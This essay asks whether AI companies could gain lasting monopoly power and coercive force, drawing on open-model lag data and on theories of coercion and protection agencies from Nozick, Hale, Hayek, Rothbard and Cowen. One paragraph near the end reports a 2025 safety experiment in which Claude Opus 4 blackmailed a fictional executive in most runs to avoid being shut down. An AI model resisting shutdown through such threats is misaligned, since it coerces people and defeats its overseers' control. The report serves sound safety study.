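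The lag is longer on some tests. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released.

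A company three months behind the leaders can keep prices down for most work, but not for the newest tasks. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The leaders may therefore keep a profitable temporary monopoly on the newest tasks, although none can keep any particular ability to itself for long.

### Distillation

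Followers catch up partly through distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the methods behind those answers, because the follower needs only the correct solution to a hard problem, which another model may have taken hundreds of attempts to find.

AI companies object to distillation because it lets rivals benefit from research without paying for it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and Anthropic has strengthened its technical defences. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The American government also sees distillation as a matter of national power. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters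 (2026) quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) relays Moonshot's reply that its July model, Kimi K3, progressed because of new designs. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved after the American companies had tightened their defences, and treats this as a counterexample to the charge that Moonshot trained on their models' outputs. The counterexample is weak because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, and outputs collected before the defences went up could have helped with that training.

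Limits on distillation work somewhat like patents. They give companies more reason to pay for research, which was Arrow's concern, but they also protect whoever is ahead. If governments enforce them strictly and the followers fall further behind, the state will be partly responsible for the resulting concentration, as Rothbard would have pointed out.

User feedback may be harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed providers could pull ahead by continually training on their customers' reactions. More customers would then produce a better model, which would attract more customers.

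### Could a lead become permanent?

Some people accept that AI companies are closely matched today but still expect one of them to win permanently. They argue that AI will speed up AI research, so the company with the best model will improve fastest and its rivals will never catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the outcome depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete that transition before any other had begun it.

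The table compares a leading company with a follower three months behind it, which is about how far the best open-weight model lags. It covers two cases, one where progress is steady and one where its speed doubles every three months. One step is the progress a company makes in three months at today's speed.

| Months | Steady: leader | Steady: follower | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: follower |
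|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 7 |

A leading company that stays one step ahead of its rivals when progress is steady would be eight steps ahead after a year of accelerating progress. That larger lead could mean having a system that can do things rivals can't defend against, rather than just a better programming assistant.

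Yet the follower is still only three months late. It reaches 15 steps in month 15, just as it would have reached four steps in month 15 under steady progress. Acceleration makes a given delay more valuable to the leader, but doesn't lengthen it. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use those three months to stop the follower from continuing along the same path. It might buy up the supply of chips, keep its best models private so that nobody can distil them, or sabotage its rivals' computers.

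The doubling may not continue either. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips and electricity. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid. Such shortages slow the leader down, but they also favour whichever company already has the most computing power.

Raschka's figures don't show the followers falling further behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. But a lag in days is a poor warning sign, because it can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. The gap in scores is more informative, and so far it has both narrowed and widened. Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3, and Gemini 4 Carbon's arrival widened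 it to about 7 within a week.

If the permanent-lead argument is right, competition will look healthy until shortly before it ends, so today's market shares are weak evidence against the argument. The argument is a reason to watch for a leading developer that suddenly stops releasing its best models or takes an unusually large share of the world's chips.

### Debt and consolidation

A financial crisis could reduce the number of AI companies without any such acceleration. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because suppliers often fund their own customers. If a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, and that company fails, the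 chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

Companies have to repay debt on schedule even if AI earns less than they expected. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could cover a few years of losses from their other businesses, but an AI company or a new cloud provider with little other income could not. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that "there will be consolidation". The survivors could then buy data centres and hire research teams cheaply, much as AT&T bought small telephone operators during the crisis of 1907.

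Bankruptcies can also help new competitors. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, new internet firms sent their traffic over cheap fibre-optic cable laid by companies that had failed. AI chips are less suited to this, because they go out of date within a few years, while cable stays useful for decades. Whether an AI crash left the industry more concentrated would depend heavily on who could still borrow money to buy the chips, and on whether antitrust authorities let the largest cloud companies buy them.

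## When does economic power become coercion?

A company that survived such a crash without serious rivals could raise its prices. The argument's second premise is that the company would also begin to coerce people. Whether that is true depends heavily on what "coercion" means.

Suppose one company supplies all the water in a town. It doubles the price for everyone, then threatens to cut off one resident's water unless she stops criticising it in the local newspaper. Most people would call the threat coercion but hesitate to say the same of the price rise, and the main theories of coercion disagree about both.

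### Threats and baselines

Modern philosophers mostly start from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out the article's conditions for coercion. The coercer wants to stop someone from doing something, and credibly says that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than refraining. The other person then refrains, partly to avoid that consequence. If a company threatens to cut off a critic's water supply unless she stops writing, and she keeps writing and loses her water, the company has only tried to coerce her.

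Ordinary trade has almost the same structure as economic coercion, since a grocer also withholds bread from anyone who doesn't pay. Nozick classed a proposal as a threat if it would leave the person worse off than a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and as an offer if it would not.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what is expected to happen otherwise, and "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how he ought to be treated. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so Nozick counted the proposal as a threat.

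The critic has had water every day and expects to keep getting it as long as she pays her bills. She would prefer that baseline to one where the company owes her nothing, so the company coerces her if she gives in. The price rise is harder to judge. Residents pay more than they expected, but *Coercion* (2026), a set of university notes, reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices is only making a worse offer.

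Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book set the standard for later work, used only the moral baseline. He thought a threat coerces people only if it would make them worse off than they ought to be and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. On this view, the January price rise would be coercive only if residents had a right to a lower price. Kiener, in *Coercion*, raises a problem for all such definitions. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, even though the threat is legitimate.

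### The law behind every bargain

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had rejected moral definitions decades earlier. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) explained that the state enforces property rights by forbidding everyone except the owner to use a thing, even peacefully, and that the owner can lift this ban for a price. Someone who buys a bag of peanuts for five cents is paying for permission to eat them. Workers with no property need an owner's permission to eat any food or farm any land, so in Hale's view the law forces them to choose between starving and obeying some employer.

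Customers and workers have power too, because they can withhold their money and labour. Hale thought every income was a payment for not using such power. On this view, the water company was already coercing its customers before January. It could double the price because they had little power to use against it, and in February it used the same power to silence someone.

Hale insisted that to call an act coercive "is not by any means to condemn it". He wanted a neutral word because the alternatives seemed circular to him: people call pressure coercive because they think it unjustified, and then condemn it because it is coercive. Legal rights are no better as a baseline. If coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition. A legislature could also stop the company's February threat from counting as coercion by repealing the company's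 duty to serve the critic, even though the critic would face the same pressure.

This is a serious problem for anyone who defines coercion by rights. But Hale's definition makes the second premise true but nearly trivial. If every price is coercive, the corner shop coerces people too, and concentration only makes the coercion more one-sided.

### The only spring in the desert

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended limited government, used a much narrower definition. He argued that a famous painter who charges an enormous fee coerces nobody, and that a monopolist normally doesn't either, since customers can do without the product. His exception was the owner of a spring in an oasis where people have settled expecting water at a reasonable price. When a second spring dries up, they have to do whatever the owner demands.

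The water company is in much the same position. Hayek's remedy was to make such a monopolist treat all customers alike. That rule would protect the critic but allow the January price rise, however steep, as long as everyone paid the same.

In his critique *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, first published in 1961, Hamowy (1981) asked at what price the sale of water becomes coercive, since an oasis with one spring has no competitive price for comparison. He also imagined an owner who considers the spring sacred and refuses to sell at all. The settlers would die of thirst, but this worse case would not count as coercion under Hayek's definition because the owner would not have forced them to do anything.

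Hayek replied in *Freedom and Coercion* (1981), reprinted in the same collection, that a seller normally adds to people's options, so charging even a very high price is not coercion. He thought the spring and the only doctor able to perform an urgent operation were exceptions, because people regard such help as a right they can count on. This accounts for the sacred spring, but it makes coercion depend on rights again.

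Market anarchists reject the exception. In a critique on the Mises Institute's website, Murray Rothbard objected that Hayek used "coercion" for both physical violence and peaceful acts such as nagging. Rothbard counted only violence and the threat of it, so the water company would coerce nobody in either month. This rule is easy to apply, but it lets an owner set any terms for something other people need to survive. Nozick (1974) set a limit on owners in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. He held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, because that leaves others worse off than if he had never claimed it. The same limit applies if every other water hole later dries up. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may set any terms, because the sick are no worse off than they were before the discovery.

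### Employers and the cost of leaving

Most people meet private power at work rather than at a spring. In her 2015 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that workers seem free and equal when they sign a contract or leave it, but are deeply subordinate in between. Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, summarises the book that followed, *Private Government*, as a claim that firms resemble authoritarian governments. Managers can change their orders without notice, and workers have no vote on them and often no appeal. Anderson even wrote of a "communist dictatorship in our midst", in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Who's in charge?*

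In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz called it a delusion to see the boss as a dictator. An employer, they wrote in a passage reproduced in Essential Scholars' *Firms Exist to Solve Problems* (2023), "can fire or sue, just as I can fire my grocer". On their view, an employer who fires a worker uses the same kind of power as a shopper who changes shops.

An employer's power over a worker resembles a shopper's power over a grocer only if the worker would lose little by leaving. Suppose two workers each earn 1,000 a week. One can start an equally good job on Monday, so her employer can demand little that she dislikes. The other would need 20 weeks to find a job, which would pay 900 a week. Leaving would cost him 20 × 1,000 + 32 × 100 = 23,200 over the next year, so he will obey any order he finds less bad than losing that much. A grocer with thousands of shoppers loses far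 less when one of them leaves.

Many workers are closer to the second case. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan looked at long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the 1980s when their firms were in trouble. About six years later, these workers still earned roughly 25% less than they would have otherwise. They had more to lose than most workers, so the study doesn't refute Alchian and Demsetz's argument as it applies to a young programmer in a large city.

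Hayek also accepted that the manager of a mining town might exercise "capricious tyranny" over a worker, and that mass unemployment could have similar effects. He thought such conditions were rare in a prosperous competitive society. His disagreement with Anderson is therefore largely about how many workers can easily leave their jobs, which economists can measure.

Concentration makes leaving harder because people have fewer places to go. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) disputes Nozick's view that a choice between low pay and starvation is not coercive as long as employers act within their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one of his examples, in which an employer offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island and prevents anyone from building a boat. The offer is coercive because the employer has blocked the better alternative. A firm does something similar when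 it buys its competitors to leave its workers or customers with no alternative.

In an interview in the University of Michigan's *Private Government*, Anderson recommends considering Germany's system of codetermination, in which workers' representatives share in running the company. This remedy doesn't require anyone to leave their job. The difficulty of leaving is also a reason to fear states, since emigrating is usually harder than changing jobs. Hayek warned that a state that was the only employer would have unlimited power to coerce.

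### A company with an army

The English East India Company began with economic power, such as the power to dismiss people, and gained the far greater power to shoot them. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. In 1661 Charles II allowed it to build forts and make war on non-Christian peoples. It spent most of its first 150 years trading from coastal settlements.

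In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the East India Company's troops to victory over the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, helped by Indian bankers and an enemy commander who had agreed to change sides. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the revenue paid for more soldiers. The company's armies grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805, most of them Indian.

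Parliament took control of the East India Company slowly. The company kept collecting taxes during a famine in 1769 and 1770 that may have killed millions, and by 1772 it needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy. Parliament granted the loan in 1773 and required the company to show ministers its correspondence about governing India. In 1784 it placed the company's political and military affairs under a government board. It ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After a rebellion that began among the company's soldiers in 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown.

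Defenders of the market can fairly reply that the East India Company was never a free-market firm. The Crown had excluded its English competitors and authorised its wars, and the Royal Navy helped it retake Calcutta a few months before Plassey. But a charter from London could not make anyone in Bengal obey, and the company could use its permission to fight because trade had made it rich and the Mughal Empire was falling apart. Its history is good evidence that a company can become a ruler where no state is strong enough to stop it, though it does little to show that competition alone would produce such a company.

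### Company towns and strike police

American industrial companies had no royal charters, so their towns better show how much power a company can gain through ordinary ownership. From 1880 George Pullman built a town near Chicago for the workers who made his railway carriages, and his company owned the houses. The economist Richard Ely described it in 1885 as "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". When orders collapsed in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter and left rents unchanged. A tenant who left town to escape these terms had to find a new home as well as a new job.

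Competition could protect workers even in company towns. The economic historian Price Fishback found that coal miners in the early twentieth century often moved between mines, and that company stores usually charged prices close to those in nearby independent shops. This protection was weakest during strikes, when companies could evict whole families and hire armed guards.

In July 1892 Carnegie Steel sent 300 agents from the Pinkerton detective agency by barge to its works at Homestead, Pennsylvania, where it had locked out the workers. At least ten people died in the fighting, and the Pinkertons surrendered. The company got its works back only when the governor sent some 8,000 state militia. Pennsylvania had also allowed railways, and later coal and iron companies, to employ their own police since the 1860s. The companies paid these police, but the state commissioned them and gave them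 their legal powers.

The companies got their money and property through the market, but the state licensed much of their private force and won the fight at Homestead with its own troops. Hale would add that eviction also depended on the state, because the law gave the landlord the right to the house. Rothbard could answer that an owner who removes a tenant after the lease has ended is only defending property. Both would agree that the companies used force, but they would disagree about who used it first.

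In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court limited what the owner of a town could do. It overturned the conviction of a woman who had handed out religious leaflets in a town owned by a shipbuilding company. The majority reasoned that the more owners open their property to the public, the more the public's rights limit their control over it. Lower courts have mostly refused to apply this reasoning to internet platforms.

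### What would count as coercion by an AI company

AI companies have already withdrawn services that others depended on. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, a programming-tool company that OpenAI was reportedly going to buy. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. The decision hurt Windsurf, but Anthropic made no known demand that Windsurf could meet to avoid it, and Windsurf could offer its users other models. This did not meet Nozick's conditions for coercion, though Hale would readily have called it coercion. In the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude, the Pentagon was the customer and was far more powerful than Anthropic.

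An AI company resembles Nozick's drug researcher, since its customers are no worse off than if it had never trained the model. Nozick thought an inventor's exclusive control should last only about as long as others would have needed to make the same discovery. For AI models, that is now often only months. A leading company that bought up the supply of chips to keep others from catching up would be more like the owner of the last water hole.

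Control of information has led to a more direct accusation of coercion. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Penske alleged that it could keep its articles out of the summaries only by giving up search traffic it could not do without. Google called the claims meritless. If Penske is right, Google made a conditional threat that Penske could escape only at great loss, much like the threat to the critic in the town.

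Slanting a chatbot's answers is a different kind of power from coercion. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. The answers misled users, but nobody threatened them, and Kiener distinguishes manipulation from coercion.

The use of force by AI companies is still conjecture. They sell to armed forces, but none is publicly known to have used AI systems to attack people for its own purposes. The possibility of someone seizing power with AI is frightening partly because AI systems, unlike the East India Company's soldiers, might not rebel.

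### AI systems as actors of their own

All these cases assume that a company is using its AI. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. They count something as an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A market doesn't qualify because no identifiable unit makes its decisions. Their examples of systems that do qualify include software that freezes bank accounts or screens job applicants. They don't claim that these systems are conscious or should be legal persons. They want checks and balances among the four actors, modelled on how constitutions divide power.

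The condition about bypassing again concerns how hard it is to leave, and the proposal rightly draws attention to systems whose decisions people can't escape. But a traffic light also meets that condition. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list other qualities that a traffic light lacks, such as operations that even the designers can't fully interpret. These qualities make a system hard to oversee, but they don't give it purposes of its own. The bank still chooses its fraud software and can replace it, and a law that treated the software as a separate actor might help the bank avoid blame.

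The proposal would fit better if an AI system made threats for ends that nobody had given it. Anthropic produced something close to this in a 2025 experiment with 16 models from several companies. Each model worked for a fictional firm and could read its emails, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. That would be coercion by almost any definition if he gave in. However, Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and it said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

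## Would competing protection firms turn into a state?

The East India Company and the Pinkertons both used force with a state behind them. The argument's third premise is that where there is no state, someone will eventually acquire a monopoly of force. Market anarchists deny this. They expect protection agencies, the firms that would replace police and courts, to keep competing as insurers do. Much of the modern debate starts from Robert Nozick, who tried to show that such firms would turn into a state without anyone intending it, and could do so without violating anyone's rights.

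### Nozick's route to the minimal state

Nozick begins with John Locke's state of nature, in which people have rights but no government to enforce them. If someone steals a farmer's horse, she has the right to take it back and punish the thief. But she might judge her own case too generously, and the thief's family might retaliate for a punishment they think excessive. She might also be too weak to punish the thief.

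Neighbours therefore form associations whose members all answer one another's calls for help. These are tiresome, because everyone is always on call and a quarrelsome or paranoid member can summon the rest at will. So some people start selling protection. Their agencies offer policies at different prices, investigate complaints before acting on them, and refuse to defend a client who takes revenge without permission.

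Sooner or later a client of one agency accuses a client of another, and the agencies disagree about who is right. Nozick considers three outcomes:

- One agency always wins the resulting fights, and the loser's clients go over to it.
- Each agency wins near its own headquarters, so clients move house or change agency until a border separates the two.
- The agencies are evenly matched, and to avoid endless fighting they agree to obey a third party's rulings.

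He argues that in every case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system for judging disputes. He thinks protection differs from other goods because its value is relative. A second-rate car still gets its owner to work, but a second-rate agency is of little use against the clients of the best one, and it becomes less useful as that one gains clients.

This "dominant protective association" is not yet a state, because a few independents still enforce their own rights and the agency protects only people who pay. In Nozick's account, the agency then forbids independents to punish its clients by methods too likely to punish the innocent. The ban turns the agency into what he calls an ultraminimal state, which controls all force except immediate self-defence but still protects only its customers. Since the ban leaves the independents less able to defend themselves, the agency owes them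 compensation, which it provides by protecting them too. Once it protects everyone in its territory, Nozick calls it a minimal state.

### Rothbard's objections

In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Murray Rothbard attacked nearly every step of Nozick's argument. The chapter also appears in Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. Some of his objections are about whether protection agencies would behave as Nozick predicted, and the rest are about whether the resulting state would be justified.

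Rothbard thought agencies would hardly ever fight, because war is expensive and drives clients away. They would choose arbitrators in advance, and clients would expect such agreements as part of the service. He denied that these agreements would form a single system. The United States had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators when he wrote, and nobody considered them a monopoly. But American courts enforce arbitrators' awards, and Nozick had suggested that people use the state's legal system because only the state can enforce a ruling on someone who rejects it.

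Rothbard also cited historical examples, writing that several courts competed for merchants' business at the fairs of medieval Champagne and that rival jurists and protection agencies flourished in Ireland for a thousand years. Neither case is as stateless as he suggested. The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the counts of Champagne provided much of the security and contract enforcement at the fairs. Early medieval Ireland had well over a hundred petty kings.

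Rothbard's ally Roy Childs predicted that a minimal state would unravel. Protecting people who don't pay would raise the price for everyone else, so more customers would want to leave, and the state would have to compensate them as well. This would be a serious problem for a business, but an organisation with a monopoly of force can tax the customers who want to leave.

Rothbard held that nobody may use force against people merely because their methods are risky. If the dominant agency could do so, the independents could equally ban its procedures, and the same principle would permit locking up whole groups of people who are statistically likely to commit crimes. He denied that compensation would make such force legitimate. A man who smashes someone's furniture has done wrong even if he pays for it afterwards, and no outsider can know how much would make up for the loss. A committed anarchist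 would hardly accept the state's protection as compensation for living under a state. Rothbard added that every state with a known origin began in violence, so even a sound argument that a state could arise justly would justify none of them.

The objections about justification don't affect the third premise, even if they are all correct, because an agency strong enough to outlaw its rivals can do so whether or not it has the right. A more serious challenge to the premise is Rothbard's prediction that agencies would settle their disputes through many separate agreements and never need a common authority.

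### Cowen's network argument

The economist Tyler Cowen accepted much of that prediction in a 1992 article, *Law as a Public Good*, but argued that it leads back to a state. Most cartels break up because members cheat or new firms enter the market. Cowen thought protection was different because each agency depends on its competitors' cooperation, since nobody wants to hire an agency whose decisions all the others ignore.

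The agencies will therefore form a network to settle disputes, and the network will need some way to deal with outlaw agencies that reject its rulings. It can cut them off or attack them, but it can do the same to a member that charges less than the agreed price or a newcomer with a better service. *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan 1993) quotes Cowen: "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly." On this view, market anarchism probably cannot have both peace and competition between agencies.

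The market anarchist David Friedman (1994), in *Law as a Private Good*, replied that nobody needs to punish outlaws, because an agency that settles its disputes by violence will lose customers through ordinary competition. He also expected there to be so many agencies that a conspiracy would be difficult. He thought that, with or without a government, armed men refrain from seizing power mainly because of their own beliefs.

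Cowen argued in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* that some outlaw agencies would find eager customers. An agency could promise never to hand over a guilty client for trial, and it would fail only if other agencies acted against it. Having many agencies did not reassure him either, because countries already have many police forces that work together. He thought the number of bodies that could make a final ruling mattered instead. If there were too many agencies to combine across a continent, they would form many small governments, as in Switzerland.

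Friedman is probably right about an agency that fights everybody, since its costs would be enormous. Cowen has the better case about one that shelters criminals but is otherwise peaceful. Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agreed with Friedman that outlaws would lose customers even without much coordination against them, but thought that even a small chance of tyranny would put most people off. Hanson's compromise was to let firms sell law and its enforcement under a central government that handled only national defence and antitrust. That gives up the market anarchists' position, because a government able to break up armed agencies would have the final say over the use of force.

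Caplan replied to Cowen that boycotts differ in who benefits from them. Shunning a violent agency is in each firm's own interest, because dealing with it could get the firm's employees killed. But a firm that shuns an honest discounter gives up a profitable deal for the benefit of the whole industry. A network might therefore keep out violent agencies easily and still fail to keep out discounters.

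Caplan also doubted that the network would be strong. A bank can't issue a credit card without a company like Visa, but an expelled protection agency could still patrol streets and guard buildings. Since most crime is local, 20 agencies in Los Angeles could make agreements with each other in pairs and rarely deal with one in Boston.

### When collusion pays

A standard result about repeated games shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose n identical agencies agree to charge a high price and together earn 100 a month, so each earns πc = 100/n. An agency that secretly undercuts the others wins all the customers and earns πd = 100, but only for one month. The others then start a price war, and everyone earns πp = 0 a month from then on.

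The discount factor, δ, is how much an agency values a profit of 1 next month compared with a profit of 1 now. Sticking to the agreement for ever is worth πc/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth πd + δπp/(1 − δ). Sticking to it is at least as good if

δ ≥ (πd − πc)/(πd − πp).

With these profits, the right-hand side is 1 − 1/n. This threshold is about 0.67 for three agencies and 0.90 for ten, so having more agencies makes collusion harder, as Friedman expected.

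Suppose each agency also earns 50 a month from business that depends on network membership. This income doesn't change the threshold when the punishment is a price war, because the cheater keeps it. Expulsion ends it, so with ten agencies πc is now 60, πd is 150 and πp is 0, and the threshold falls to 90/150 = 0.60. Customers may also hesitate to join an agency that is about to be expelled. If, as a result, undercutting earns the cheater only 40 that month instead of 100, the threshold drops to 30/90 = 0.33.

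| Punishment for cheating | 3 agencies | 10 agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Price war | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Expulsion | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Expulsion, with customers wary of the cheater | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Whether agencies can collude depends heavily on how long cheating stays hidden. At an interest rate of 10% a year, if detection took one month, the discount factor for that period would be about 0.99, and even ten agencies could collude by threatening a price war. If detection took five years, the discount factor would be about 0.62. The threat of a price war would then not deter cheating even among three agencies, but the threat of expulsion still could among ten.

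Caplan's point about guards and patrols affects the same threshold. The smaller the share of its income an agency loses when expelled, the closer the threshold moves back to that of a price war. The formula also assumes that the other members will carry out the punishment. It shows only that collusion could last, and agencies might never agree to collude.

### Arbitration and the barrier to newcomers

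In 1999, Cowen and Daniel Sutter generalized the argument into what they called the paradox of cooperation. A society with norms strong enough to make people cooperate for good purposes will also be good at forming cartels. Pirate crews, for example, wrote rules against theft on board and elected quartermasters to restrain their captains, as Cato Unbound describes. That order made them better at robbing other ships.

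In *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, Caplan and Stringham (2003) replied that Cowen had failed to distinguish cooperation that enforces itself from cooperation that doesn't. They compared arbitration to driving on the same side of the road, where nobody gains by breaking the rule. Collusion, they argued, is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by cheating whatever the others do. In the formula's terms, an agency that refuses to arbitrate ends up in a costly fight, so πd is lower than πc and the threshold is below zero. Even an agency that cared nothing for the future would arbitrate, though it would not keep to a price agreement.

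Cowen and Sutter (2005) accepted in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration. But they denied that arbitration is as simple as a traffic rule, because agencies also care about who wins. They imagined a dispute between two agencies, Able and Baker, in which each can challenge or back down. The table shows how each agency ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Able's ranking listed first.

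| | Baker challenges | Baker backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Able challenges | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Able backs down | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

If one protection agency is sure to challenge, the other does best to back down. Peace can therefore depend on one agency always giving way, even when its client is the victim. Clients will leave that agency, and the market will concentrate. An arbitrator can prevent this by deciding each case on the evidence, but the agencies need procedures for choosing arbitrators, admitting members and expelling those who ignore rulings.

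An organisation with these procedures can also refuse to arbitrate with a newcomer. In Cowen and Sutter's example, the members vote to keep out a new agency called Young Guns and to stand firm in every dispute with it. Caplan and Stringham would expect Able, one of the members, to settle with Young Guns on its own, because fighting is expensive and the other members share the benefit. But Able has selfish reasons to stand firm. It could be expelled for giving in, its clients might move to a tougher agency, and other members might help in a fight. The organisation can also police cheating by dropping any arbitrator who works for outsiders.

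Cowen and Sutter are persuasive about this barrier but less so about what follows. They concede that a network might be unable to fix prices, at least at first, and that their account of how a core group of agencies moves on to taxation is "more speculative". Their example from American college sport shows how far such a body can go without taxing anyone. Colleges founded the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. It later used its power over the rules to limit what colleges could give their players. From 1952 it punished colleges that paid more, and a rival association did not stop it.

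### "Unnecessary but inevitable"

Randall Holcombe, an economist at Florida State University, thought force would produce a state even without an arbitration network. In *Government: Unnecessary but Inevitable* (2004), he agreed with market anarchists that people can supply public goods without government, but argued that strong groups will impose one on weaker groups because they profit from it. They would act much like Mancur Olson's stationary bandits, armed groups that settle and tax regularly instead of raiding. He advised people who value liberty to set up a limited government before a worse one is imposed on them.

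In *Is Government Inevitable?*, Leeson and Stringham (2005) replied that predators don't always gain by ruling. If both sides are equally strong, each risks losing, and even a side that reliably wins may lose more in the fight than it gains. Weak people can also make trading with them more profitable than robbing them. In nineteenth-century West Central Africa, armed middlemen travelled inland to obtain goods for export and could easily have robbed the producers. The producers kept nothing in stock and traded on credit, with a middleman paying first and collecting the goods later. This gave him a reason to keep the producers alive and protect them from other robbers.

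Holcombe pointed out that governments rule everywhere, except perhaps in places such as Somalia. Leeson and Stringham answered that someone in 1500 could have dismissed democracy on similar evidence. They listed many societies that had long been stateless, including the Tiv of West Africa, who numbered more than a million, and noted that states have no world government above them. Holcombe replied that these societies were poor, so a ruler had little to take, and that governments had since absorbed all of them except Somalia. He added that governments rule mostly by threat, which is cheap, as the American tax authority's budget was less than 0.5% of federal revenue.

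Block (2005), in *Governmental Inevitability*, agreed that the state is unnecessary but denied that it is inevitable, and objected even more strongly to the advice to set one up in advance. Inevitability alone would not justify that advice, since the founders must also be able to bind whoever rules after them. Leeson and Stringham argued that a public united enough to keep a government small would also be united enough to do without one.

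Holcombe conceded that his analysis covered only the coming decades, not centuries. This greatly weakens his claim that the state is inevitable. It weakens the third premise much less as applied to AI, because people will probably decide who governs AI within those decades.

### Medieval Iceland

Iceland is the market anarchists' favourite example. From about 930 it had courts and a national assembly but no king, army or police. Farmers chose which of some 40 chieftains to follow, and chieftains could buy and sell their positions. The winner of a case had to enforce the judgment with help from friends or a chieftain. A loser who ignored it became an outlaw, whom anyone could legally kill and nobody could legally shelter (Constantin, *Non-State Courts*).

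The system lasted for more than three centuries. In 1979 David Friedman estimated that the fighting of its last five decades, which Icelanders remembered as intolerably violent, killed people at roughly the same rate as murder did in the United States when he wrote. His figures come from sagas, which may have left out many poor victims, but they do not suggest a war of all against all.

By the early thirteenth century, however, about half a dozen families controlled most of the chieftaincies, and many farmers no longer had a real choice of chieftain. One explanation is that chieftains who owned churches kept part of the tithe introduced in 1097, so they depended less on satisfying their followers. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the king of Norway, who had spent years recruiting leading chieftains and playing them off against each other. Competition among protectors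 did give way to concentration and then to a state, but it took much longer than Nozick's account suggests, and the state came from abroad.

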